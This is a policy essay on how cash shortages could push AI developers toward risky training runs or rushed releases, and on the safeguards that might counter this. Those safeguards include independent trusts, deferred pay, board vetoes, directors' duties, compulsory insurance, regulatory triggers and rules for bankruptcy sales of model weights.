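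A safety reserve would have to be held outside the company. If the developer keeps $1bn of its own cash and labels it a safety reserve, its board can relabel it in a crisis, and creditors can claim it in a bankruptcy. A trust with independent trustees is much safer, provided the developer sets it up early, because US bankruptcy courts can often undo a transfer that an insolvent company made in the previous two years without receiving fair value.

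A developer could still undermine the trust by cutting its own safety spending by the amount the trust provides. The trustees should therefore pay only if the developer keeps its own safety spending at an agreed level. They should also be able to prepay for computing capacity in their own name, because safety researchers can't do much if a cloud provider cuts off the developer's account.

Even a well-funded trust can't make a developer postpone a launch. It could pay testers for another month, but it couldn't easily replace the sales lost during the delay. A trust is a good way to protect research and security staff from budget cuts, but preventing hurried releases also requires a separate rule about testing time.

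### Paying executives like lenders

Executives with large shareholdings have the same reason to gamble as other owners. A company can offset this by promising to pay them a fixed sum in several years, which they might lose if the company fails.

If an executive owns 1% of the developer with $12bn of debt, those shares would be worth $36m on average if the company gambles on the training run and nothing if it is cautious. Suppose the company also promises the executive $60m of deferred pay, which ranks equally with its other debts. This pay is worth $55m if the company is cautious and $16m on average if it gambles. The executive can then expect a total of $55m from caution and $52m from the run, and so prefers caution. A founder with 10% of the shares would need more than $550m of deferred pay to prefer caution.

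Deferred pay wouldn't discourage the early release in the example, because it makes executives think like lenders. The company could threaten to cancel that pay after a disaster, but the threat would be weak because the company could then pay only about 2% of its debts, and the executive would lose almost all of the pay anyway.

A trustee outside the company could hold the money instead. The early release would add about $5m to the average value of the executive's shares. If the executive forfeited the money only after a disaster, which has a 1% chance, the trustee would have to hold almost $500m to outweigh that gain. If the executive forfeited it for skipping the tests, just over $5m would be enough. As with Tan's deposits, the penalty can be about a hundred times smaller when it is triggered by the skipped precaution rather than by the harm.

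The board's pay committee normally decides whether to enforce such a rule, and it might excuse an executive whose early launch had just saved the company. The trustee should therefore rely on the outside testers' record of when they received the model, and pay any forfeited money to someone other than the company.

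## Boards, charters and directors' duties

Lenders may approve a dangerous release when a developer is in financial trouble, so someone inside the company would probably have to refuse. The chief executive can refuse, but may also be the person most determined to keep the company in business. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Whether it would do so depends on directors' legal duties, who chose the directors and who can remove them.

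### What a public benefit corporation has to weigh

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

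Delaware's statute doesn't give any of these a fixed weight. Suppose that delaying a launch would cost shareholders $3bn and prevent $5bn of expected harm to outsiders. The directors could probably either delay or launch on schedule, because a court will uphold an informed and disinterested decision if any person of sound judgment would approve it.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2m worth if that is less. OpenAI isn't listed yet, so its shareholders would need to hold about $25bn worth of shares at its latest valuation. People whom a model might harm can't sue on this ground, though they may be able to claim damages from the company after an accident.

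Shareholders are more likely to complain that a board was too cautious than that it was too reckless, so the legal form mainly protects directors who want to be careful. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* But directors who want to rush a release can use the same law by arguing that humanity would be worse off if their company failed and less careful rivals took its place.

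### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive either. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with others who would act in time. That could work for a training run that takes months, but may well be too slow for a launch planned for next week.

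Anthropic has to warn the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares, according to loops. The trustees should therefore learn about a crisis sale of the company before it happens. A risky training run or a hurried launch of Anthropic's own product involves neither kind of transfer, so the requirement to give notice of transfers would not cover it.

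Even the Trust's majority on the board is not fully secure. Shortly before the stock-market listing, the Trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If this rule survived the listing, a single vacancy could still let the chief executive win a vote that the Trust's directors opposed.

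Anthropic's seven founders hold a different special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four founders can decide how to use it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders if the founders can't form a majority, and that the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

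Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, Fortune (2026) reported. Now the founders and employees can overrule it together, according to thezvi. Employees vote through their own class of shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. In a cash crisis, the Trust might block a launch that could save the founders' and employees' jobs, and they could vote to overrule it. Many of them joined because they care about safety, so it is hard to predict how they would vote.

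Money may not influence the founders much. The founders' shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company. A gamble that lost $3bn on average would cost the seven founders together about $300m, or only about $60m after they gave away the 80% of their shares they have pledged. Their choice would depend more on whether they believed in the project and wanted to stay in charge. Managers of young drug companies had similar motives for continuing to develop weak drugs.

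Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Committees like this normally advise the full board, which can overrule them. thezvi considered the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be less of a weakness in cases of financial distress, because one trustee, Ben Bernanke, ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and should be better than most AI researchers at recognising financial trouble.

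### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings set out her conditions in a *Statement of No Objection*, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

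Under these terms, only the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance three interests.

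The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The published terms give the committee no power to refuse a training run merely because the run would use up the company's reserves.

The main weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. If the Foundation dismissed the company's board, most of the Foundation's directors would lose their own seats on it. The Delaware terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.

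The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake, unlike Anthropic's Trust. In the restructuring, it received a stake of about 26% in OpenAI, worth around $130bn at the time. If the company were close to insolvency, the Foundation, like any other owner, would have much to gain from a successful gamble and little left to lose. The directors would not personally profit, but they might be thinking of the charitable work the money could pay for.

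The table shows who could refuse, and how secure that person's position is.

| Who | Power over a risky run or release | Who can remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Can refuse either | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Can refuse either | The Trust, for most directors; the founders' share normally decides the other seats |
| Anthropic's Trust | Can only replace directors | The founders together with employees |
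| OpenAI's chief executive | Can refuse either | The company's board |
| OpenAI's company board | Can refuse either | The Foundation |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release | The Foundation's board, which chooses its members |

As described on the cover of Anthropic's filing and in the conditions set by the attorneys general, none of these powers grows stronger when cash runs low. A director who can refuse a $15bn training run when the company has $200bn gains no extra power when it has $20bn.

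Financial pressure might even weaken these safeguards. A commentator interviewed by Fortune said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because the company's structure was making it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so it could not do this quietly. But an attorney general might find it difficult to insist on the original terms if OpenAI said that keeping them would put thousands of people out of work.

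### Directors' duties as insolvency approaches

Directors normally manage a company for the long-term benefit of its shareholders. Risk shifting is attractive to owners because creditors bear some of the losses. If directors' duty extended to creditors as the company approached insolvency, they would have to take those losses into account.

A Delaware judge, William Allen, explained this problem in *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe* (1991), a dispute over control of the film studio MGM. He imagined a company that owes its bondholders $12m and has only one asset, a court judgment for $51m that the other side has appealed. If the appeal goes ahead, the company has a 25% chance of keeping the full $51m, a 70% chance of getting $4m and a 5% chance of getting nothing. It can settle instead. The table shows the average outcomes if the other side offers $12.5m or $17.5m.

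| | Company receives | Creditors receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle for $12.5m | $12.5m | $12m | $0.5m |
| Settle for $17.5m | $17.5m | $12m | $5.5m |
| Fight the appeal | $15.55m | $5.8m | $9.75m |

In either case, the owners prefer to fight and the creditors prefer to settle. A board seeking the most value for the company as a whole would reject $12.5m and accept $17.5m. Allen wrote that directors of a company near insolvency owe their duty to the whole enterprise, not only to its shareholders.

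Becker and Strömberg (2012), in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts*, tested whether the 1991 ruling changed what companies did by comparing companies under Delaware law with companies under other states' laws, before and after the ruling. Delaware companies took less risk afterward, but they also invested more and were more likely to sell new shares. These changes occurred only among companies relatively close to default, so a general difference between Delaware and other states is less likely to have caused them.

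A board that cares about the company's total value should avoid both risk shifting and debt overhang, so the theory predicts less risk and more investment. Becker and Strömberg also found that Delaware companies then borrowed more and used fewer covenants, probably because lenders felt they needed less protection. This is good evidence that directors' duties can affect financial risk, but not about whether companies became safer for outsiders.

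Later rulings made the duty much weaker. In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors of a solvent company must keep working for its shareholders, even when insolvency is near. Creditors can sue only once the company is insolvent, and then only on the company's behalf, so any compensation goes to the company. Becker and Strömberg's results may therefore overstate the effect of Delaware law today.

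*Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015) left directors even more freedom. Quadrant held debt in a company called Athilon and accused its board of making riskier investments to benefit the owner, who would gain if the investments succeeded. This is almost exactly what economists call risk shifting. In 2014 the court dismissed that part of the claim, treating the investments as an ordinary business decision, but let Quadrant challenge payments to the owner. In 2015 it added that directors aren't liable for continuing to run an insolvent company if they honestly believe it may become profitable, even if creditors lose more as a result.

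Once the developer that owes $12bn became insolvent, its directors would have trouble defending the training run if they expected it to leave the company worth $6.8bn on average instead of $11bn. But if they sincerely thought the run had a 50% chance of success instead of 20%, they would expect the company to be worth $15.5bn on average and could go ahead. Experiments have found that people who stand to gain from a risk tend to become more optimistic about it, so honest directors could approve a very bad gamble.

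British law requires directors to consider creditors somewhat earlier. In *BTI v. Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court ruled that this duty arises when a company is insolvent or close to it, or when an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. A real but distant risk of insolvency isn't enough. Once the duty arises, creditors' interests count for more as the company's situation gets worse, and come first when an insolvent liquidation is inevitable.

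The directors in that case paid a €135m dividend to the parent company in 2009, when it was uncertain how much their company would owe towards cleaning up a polluted US river. The company was solvent at the time and did not enter insolvency proceedings until 2018, so the directors had not breached the duty. A British AI developer with two years of cash and a small chance of a huge claim against it would probably be in a similar position.

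### When creditors and the public want different things

A duty to creditors can help the victims of an accident that has already happened, because people with a claim for damages are creditors, but it does not help people whom a future release might harm.

A developer's public purpose could even work against its creditors. Suppose an insolvent developer owes $12bn, and its only valuable asset is an AI model. One buyer offers $10bn and makes no promises about safety. Another offers $9bn and promises to keep the existing protections. Selling to the second buyer would better serve the public purpose, but the creditors would receive $1bn less.

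Directors of a public benefit corporation could argue that the law requires them to weigh safety as well as money. The creditors could answer that the directors had wasted $1bn of the company's value, and sue on the company's behalf. Under the statute, only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance safety and money, and they have little reason to sue if their shares are worthless. So the creditors, who want the highest price, would have the strongest legal and financial reasons to challenge the directors.

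Delaware courts don't appear to have settled how the two duties fit together. In a US bankruptcy, a judge would also have to approve the sale. Judges can accept a lower bid that is better in other respects, but creditors can object. While it is financially healthy, a developer could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its charter and loan agreements that any buyer of its models must meet certain security standards. Lenders would then know about the possible loss before they lent.

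### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and nobody had the legal power to overrule them.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned valuable equity. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman kept his seat.

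This is strong evidence that a board's formal power can fail when the people the company depends on are willing to leave. A board may have the right to stop a launch, but it can't make researchers stay or investors invest more. The directors also hurt their own case by explaining very little, which left staff and investors to choose between a popular chief executive and an accusation without details.

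The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is limited evidence of how a board's veto on safety grounds would fare. A law firm's investigation concluded that concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances had not caused the dismissal, according to OpenAI's summary in March 2024. Dismissing a chief executive is also much more drastic than postponing a product. Employees who would resign over a dismissal might tolerate a delay, particularly if they could read the reasons for it.

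Staff at a company running out of money would have different incentives. Their shares might be worth very little, so they would have less to lose by leaving and less reason to defend a chief executive who had failed. Investors would have more power than they did in 2023, because the company would need their money within months. They could offer it on condition that certain directors resigned.

TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel assured customers and investors during the OpenAI dispute that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said "I think we could" see a repeat there, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Her view is more plausible because, although the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, a board with a majority of its appointees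 could, and Anthropic depends on its staff and suppliers just as OpenAI does.

### A veto that the chief executive can't lift

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the launch goes ahead if the committee hesitates or hears about a problem too late. A stronger design would require a safety committee's written approval before every major release, so that a launch would have to wait while the committee was undecided.

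Committee members should not own shares in the company, and they should serve fixed terms that the board can't end early because it dislikes their decisions. Any dismissal could require approval from an outsider, such as an attorney general or an independent trustee. The rules should also cover vacancies, so that nobody can weaken the committee by leaving a seat empty.

The committee needs its own access to test results and to outside testers. When it refuses a release, it should publish its reasons soon afterwards, leaving out details that would help attackers. The board in 2023 might have kept more support if it had given staff specific reasons they could judge.

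This committee would be good at stopping hurried releases but might not stop a financial gamble, because safety experts have no special ability to judge whether a $15bn training run is a good investment.

### Spending limits that start when cash runs low

A board could adopt a rule that transfers decisions about very large projects to its independent directors when the company's runway gets short. It should calculate the runway from the cash that would remain after the project. Suppose a developer has $40bn, spends a net $2bn a month and wants to spend $18bn on a training run. Its runway is twenty months before the run and eleven months after it. With a twelve-month limit, the decision would go to the independent directors only if the rule counted the cash left after the run.

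The forecast behind the calculation matters even more. OpenAI's reported $100bn would last 30 months on its current forecast for 2027, but only about 14 months if revenue matched the older forecast and spending went ahead as planned. With an 18-month limit, a change in the sales forecast would decide whether the rule applied. A safer rule would assume that revenue stays at its current level and include all computing bills due under existing contracts. Managers should also have to count related projects together, or they could split one large run into several small ones.

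An early trigger is important because the companies that gambled in other industries did so while they still had money. By the time a developer is down to three months of cash, its directors may have little left to protect.

A rule that stops a developer from spending its reserves on a new model when its cash runway is short could make releases more dangerous if adopted without other safeguards. The developer would have more reason to rush out an existing model. The rule should therefore also fix the minimum testing time and prevent the board from changing the safety committee until the runway recovers.

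The board could undo all of this by changing the rule. A bylaw that the directors can amend on their own gives little protection in a crisis. A charter provision is harder to change, because amending it normally also requires a shareholder vote. But at Anthropic the founders' votes would usually decide the outcome. The charter could also require the Trust's consent to any change, or the Foundation's consent at OpenAI.

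### Money for an orderly closure

A developer that fails suddenly could leave its models poorly guarded. Security staff who expect not to be paid will look for other jobs, and a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. The company might also keep its models running but stop monitoring how customers use them.

A closure reserve would pay for a core staff to guard the weights, monitor use and move customers to other suppliers until the company found a buyer or shut its models down. Employing 400 people for six months at $1m a year each would cost $200m, less than two days of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026. Independent trustees would have to hold the money, for the same reason they should hold money for safety research. The company would also need retention bonuses, since people rarely stay at a failing company for an ordinary salary.

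The reserve may be most useful before the company closes. Directors who think failure would leave dangerous models unguarded have a defensible reason to approve one last gamble to save the company. They can refuse more easily if they know the company can close safely.

### Could a veto starve the company?

Suppose a developer has $3bn left and loses $1.5bn a month. A new model would bring in enough revenue to save it, but the safety committee wants three more months of tests. The cash will last only two months, so the company would fail if the committee blocked the release. Its models might then go to a less careful buyer. The committee's members would know this, and might approve the release despite their doubts. Investors might also pay less for shares in a company if a committee could block its most important product, which would make a shortage of money more likely in the first place.

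The cost to investors is probably modest if they know about the veto in advance. If they saw a 5% chance of it one day destroying a fifth of a $1tn company's value, the expected loss would be $10bn, or 1%. Anthropic raised $81.3bn from the public even though it disclosed in its filing that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests in the short, medium or long term, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. Investors evidently accept some limits on profit, though a binding veto would be a bigger concession than that warning.

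The risk that a delay will make the company run out of money depends mostly on when the committee gets involved. If the company has enough cash for twelve months, a three-month delay uses a quarter of it, and the company can look for funding or a buyer in the meantime. The committee could also allow a limited release, for instance to a few hundred vetted business customers, which would bring in some revenue while the tests continued.

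This won't help every company, because some developers will reach their last two months of money with a model that isn't ready. The committee will then have to choose between a risky release and closing the company. If the model could cause a catastrophe, closing is clearly better for everyone except the owners, the staff and perhaps the creditors. But release may be the safer choice if the model is only slightly riskier than those already on sale and the company's likely buyer is known to be careless.

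It would be reasonable to let the committee consider this, but doing so would give every desperate chief executive an argument for approval. The committee should therefore accept that argument only when a named buyer has made an offer, and only after comparing the buyer's safety record with the company's own.

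## Rules imposed from outside the company

A company that is short of money can abandon most of the safeguards it adopted voluntarily. Legislators can impose rules that remain binding, and they can give outsiders a financial reason to keep the company careful. For instance, an insurer that would have to pay for an accident may refuse to cover a developer that skips safety tests.

### Bonds for Texas oil producers

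When an oil or gas well runs dry, its owner has to seal it to prevent leaks. Many small Texas producers went bankrupt instead and left the job to the state. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to provide a financial guarantee, usually a bond. The issuer of a bond promises to pay for the clean-up, up to a limit, if the producer doesn't. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

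Boomhower (2019) measured the effects of the bond requirement in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. The state had assigned the renewal months, so he could compare the output of producers that already needed a bond with that of similar producers that didn't need one yet. The figures below come from the paper's online appendix.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
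| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down 5% |
| Unsealed wells left behind by departing producers, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The producers that left were mostly small. In the first year, 28% of the smallest fifth left, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Premiums depended on a producer's finances and safety record, and those with the worst environmental records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Larger companies took over most of the lost production. The fall in blowouts is weaker evidence than the other findings, because Boomhower could count blowouts only for the whole state.

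The bonds were far too small to pay for the damage. A producer with ten wells needed a bond of $25,000, but sealing a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The rule probably worked because producers couldn't renew their licences unless someone would guarantee them.

It did not solve the problem for good. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells with no known or solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow* (2026). ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* reported that oil companies see little reason to seal wells to get a tiny bond back, and use bankruptcy to leave the government with the cost.

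Companies can also sell their worst wells to financially weaker owners. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue companies, and that new owners were less likely to seal the wells they bought. An AI developer could similarly move an old model, along with the job of monitoring its users, into a subsidiary with little money.

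One remedy is to keep the seller liable. S&P Global reported, while appeals were pending, that a federal ruling in the bankruptcy of the offshore producer Fieldwood Energy let hundreds of millions of dollars in clean-up costs pass to insurers and previous owners such as BP and Shell.

### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Texas could tolerate losing hundreds of small oil producers, but a government would find it much harder to let an insurer shut down OpenAI. Compulsory insurance for AI developers would therefore need a different design.

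Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to outweigh this effect by inspecting companies, pricing their risks and refusing coverage. He expects insurers to try hardest when a single accident could cost them a fortune, since they can't afford to learn the right price by paying claims for a few years. Insurers that specialize in one industry also tend to do better, especially mutuals, which belong to their customers.

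His main example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. But the company already insured plant operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. After the accident, the industry set up a mutual insurer and a safety institute that inspects plants. Operators must now belong to the institute to buy cover from the mutual insurer.

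Trout says a badly designed insurance requirement would demand only about $100m of cover (less than OpenAI burns in a day), let insurers exclude catastrophes and allow a large company to insure itself through a subsidiary. He would prefer one that covers only catastrophic risks, forbids self-insurance through subsidiaries and encourages developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual.

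A mutual insurer for AI developers would have very few members, and they would be direct rivals. They would have good reason to watch a member that was running out of money, since they would share the cost of its accidents. But they could also use the insurer to keep a competitor's model off the market, so independent directors would have to decide whom to cover.

Trout thinks that rivalry, overconfidence and the temptation to leave expensive safety research to others distort developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does. If he is right, an insurer would help mainly by requiring the same minimum precautions from every developer, so that none fell behind by being careful.

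The law professor Gabriel Weil puts more emphasis on making developers pay for harm. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he proposed holding developers liable even when nobody can prove negligence, letting courts award larger punitive damages, and requiring liability insurance by law. Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), explains that Weil's punitive damages would apply to harms linked to risks too large to insure.

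Suppose one kind of carelessness leads to 200 incidents costing $50m each for every catastrophe costing $1tn. Nobody could collect $1tn after the catastrophe, so courts would add $5bn to the damages for each smaller incident. A developer would then have reason to prevent the carelessness before a catastrophe. A developer with little money couldn't pay the $5bn either, which is why insurance matters to the proposal.

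Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to inspect anyone. Weil (2026) also argued in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers would judge risks better than auditors chosen by the developers, because insurers would have their money at stake.

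Trout notes that Weil wants the insurance to pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. Suppose a developer has $30bn, a $20bn policy and an accident that costs $40bn. Under an ordinary policy, the insurer would pay $20bn and the developer would pay the other $20bn, leaving it with $10bn. Under Weil's version, the developer would pay its entire $30bn and the insurer would pay the last $10bn. The victims get full compensation either way, but Weil's version gives the owners more reason to prevent the accident.

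The difference almost disappears once the developer has only $1bn left. Its owners then have little to lose under either policy, while the insurer would have to pay the full $20bn. The insurer therefore has the strongest reason to insist on safety tests when the owners have the weakest.

Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year for a risk this new, or at least $2bn for $20bn of cover. Legislators should make developers pay for a year or more in advance, so that a company can't save money by letting its policy lapse during a crisis.

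Some economists would rather require dangerous companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this could bring a company closer to failure. A developer with $30bn that burns $2bn a month can last fifteen months. If the law required it to keep $20bn, it would break the rule after five.

Catastrophe bonds could supplement insurance. Investors pay money into an account and earn interest on it, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggested using these bonds to cover extreme AI risks that ordinary insurers can't, and to push developers towards stricter safety standards. A developer in financial trouble couldn't spend the money in the account on a training run.

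A proposal in Lawfare would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't afford to pay, which would give them reason to worry about a financially desperate rival. But in the American nuclear industry, shared liability seems to have changed operators' behaviour less than an actual disaster did. Trout points out that operators have had to share the cost of large accidents since 1975, but set up their mutual insurer and safety institute only after Three Mile Island.

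### Supervision that tightens as money runs out

Regulators in some other industries watch a company more closely, or make it provide more money, when its finances weaken.

| Industry in the United States | Trigger | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Capital falls below 4%, then 3%, then about 2% of assets | Limit growth and demand a recovery plan, then replace managers or force a sale, then close the bank |
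| Airlines | Signs of distress, such as layoffs or a bankruptcy filing | Inspect more often, and ground the airline if it is unsafe |
| Nuclear plants | The closure fund is too small, or a parent company that guarantees it fails a financial test | Demand more money or a different guarantee |

The rule for banks, called prompt corrective action, dates from 1991. Congress had seen regulators let failing savings institutions stay open for years, so it set capital limits that require regulators to act in stages as a bank's capital falls. They must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days of its reaching the last stage.

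The results are mixed. The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that, of the banks that went through this process after 2008 because of weak capital, every one that failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. But the process did help regulators close banks in an orderly way and encouraged some banks to raise capital.

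The main weakness of rules based on a company's accounts is that the accounts show trouble late. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when it collapsed in March 2023. A rule for AI developers should therefore depend on forecasts of cash and computing bills rather than on the value of the company's assets.

The Federal Aviation Administration relies more on inspectors' judgment, and there is little evidence on how well its extra inspections work. They can miss falsified records, as the case of Eastern Air Lines shows. In 1988, when the airline was losing money and fighting its unions, the agency inspected its whole fleet and found it safe. Two years later prosecutors charged Eastern and several of its managers with falsifying maintenance records over a period that included the inspection, and the airline pleaded guilty to some of the charges. To detect similar falsification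 at an AI developer, inspectors would need access to the original test logs and to the staff who ran the tests.

Nuclear operators must build up a fund for closing each plant, usually in a trust they don't control. They report on the fund to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least every two years, and must tell the commission at once if they file for bankruptcy. Some rely instead on a guarantee from a parent company, which must pass a financial test every year. If the parent fails, the operator must find another guarantee within months.

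This system has protected closure money quite well. When FirstEnergy Solutions, which ran four reactors, filed for bankruptcy in 2018, its creditors could not take its closure funds. However, the funds can be too small. After the stock market fell in 2008, the commission found shortfalls at 18 plants. A closure fund for an AI developer should therefore hold cash or government bonds rather than shares, especially shares in AI companies.

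An AI regulator could combine these approaches. When a developer had less than eighteen months of cash left, the regulator could send inspectors to check that the developer wasn't shortening test periods or leaving security jobs unfilled. Below twelve months, the regulator could require the developer to get permission for each major release. Managers and shareholders couldn't repeal this rule, unlike one set by the board.

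If a regulator announced that a developer had crossed a limit, it might frighten the developer's investors and suppliers and cause the failure it was worried about. Bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential for this reason. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would then have to resist pressure to give a famous company more time.

### What AI laws require now

Three of the main laws on frontier AI neither require developers to carry insurance nor give regulators extra powers when a developer's finances weaken.

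California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and frontier developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty of $1m per violation is small compared with the roughly $5m an hour that OpenAI expects to burn.

Some of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500m of revenue in the previous year. A developer whose revenue collapsed could therefore have fewer legal duties just when it had most reason to cut corners. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above this limit, but a heavily funded start-up with few customers might fall below it. Counting a developer's spending on computing as well as its revenue would solve this problem.

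New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff should therefore know how to recognise a company in financial trouble, but the Act doesn't let them impose stricter safety rules on one.

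The EU AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. The Act requires the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems to buy insurance, but it does not require developers to do so.

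The laws are still useful when money is short. A developer that has published how it tests its models could cut that testing only by breaking its word or publicly changing the document, and its employees could report a breach. But a reporting duty doesn't provide money to pay victims or guard a model's weights.

### Who controls a bankrupt developer's models

Large companies that go bankrupt in the United States usually file under Chapter 11, which leaves the existing managers in charge and stops creditors from collecting their debts. An AI developer's managers would keep control of the model weights. They could probably continue serving customers without asking the court, but would need its approval for anything outside the ordinary course of business, such as selling the company's main model. If the company closes down instead, a trustee takes control, and most trustees are lawyers or accountants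 who have never had to protect anything like a frontier model.

Other parties also have some power over the weights. A lender may have a security claim on them, and a cloud provider runs the machines that store them. An unpaid provider may ask the court to let it end the contract. The company might also run out of cash too quickly to find a buyer, as Builder.ai did.

In a sale, the company normally starts by finding a first bidder, whose offer sets a minimum price. The court then approves rules for an auction, other bidders get a few weeks to examine the business, and the judge holds a hearing on the winning bid. The buyer can usually take the assets free of the old company's debts.

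A bankruptcy sale can also be fast. In September 2008 a judge approved the sale of Lehman Brothers' main American brokerage business to Barclays within a week of Lehman's bankruptcy filing, because the business was losing value by the day. An AI developer whose researchers were leaving would make the same argument for a quick sale, but a week is not enough time to check whether a buyer can keep a dangerous model secure.

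Competition authorities can oppose a purchase that would reduce competition, and the US government can block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds. But the government has no general power to block an American buyer just for being careless with AI.

Congress could require an independent examiner for any sale of frontier model weights. There is a precedent in the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe in 2025. Customers feared that a buyer would misuse their DNA data, so the court appointed an independent ombudsman to examine the privacy risks. A non-profit led by one of the company's founders eventually bought the business for $305m and promised to keep its privacy protections. American bankruptcy law has special rules for selling personal data, but none for AI models.

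### Duties that bind the next owner

A developer's own safety policy wouldn't automatically bind a buyer of its model. Someone who buys the whole company takes over its contracts and charter, but someone who buys only the weights may take on none of these obligations unless the sale agreement includes them.

Legal duties may not transfer either. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A company that bought the weights and ran them unchanged could argue that it had done neither. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated anyone who acquired full rights to a model as its developer. In nuclear power, nobody can take over a reactor without the regulator's consent, even in a bankruptcy.

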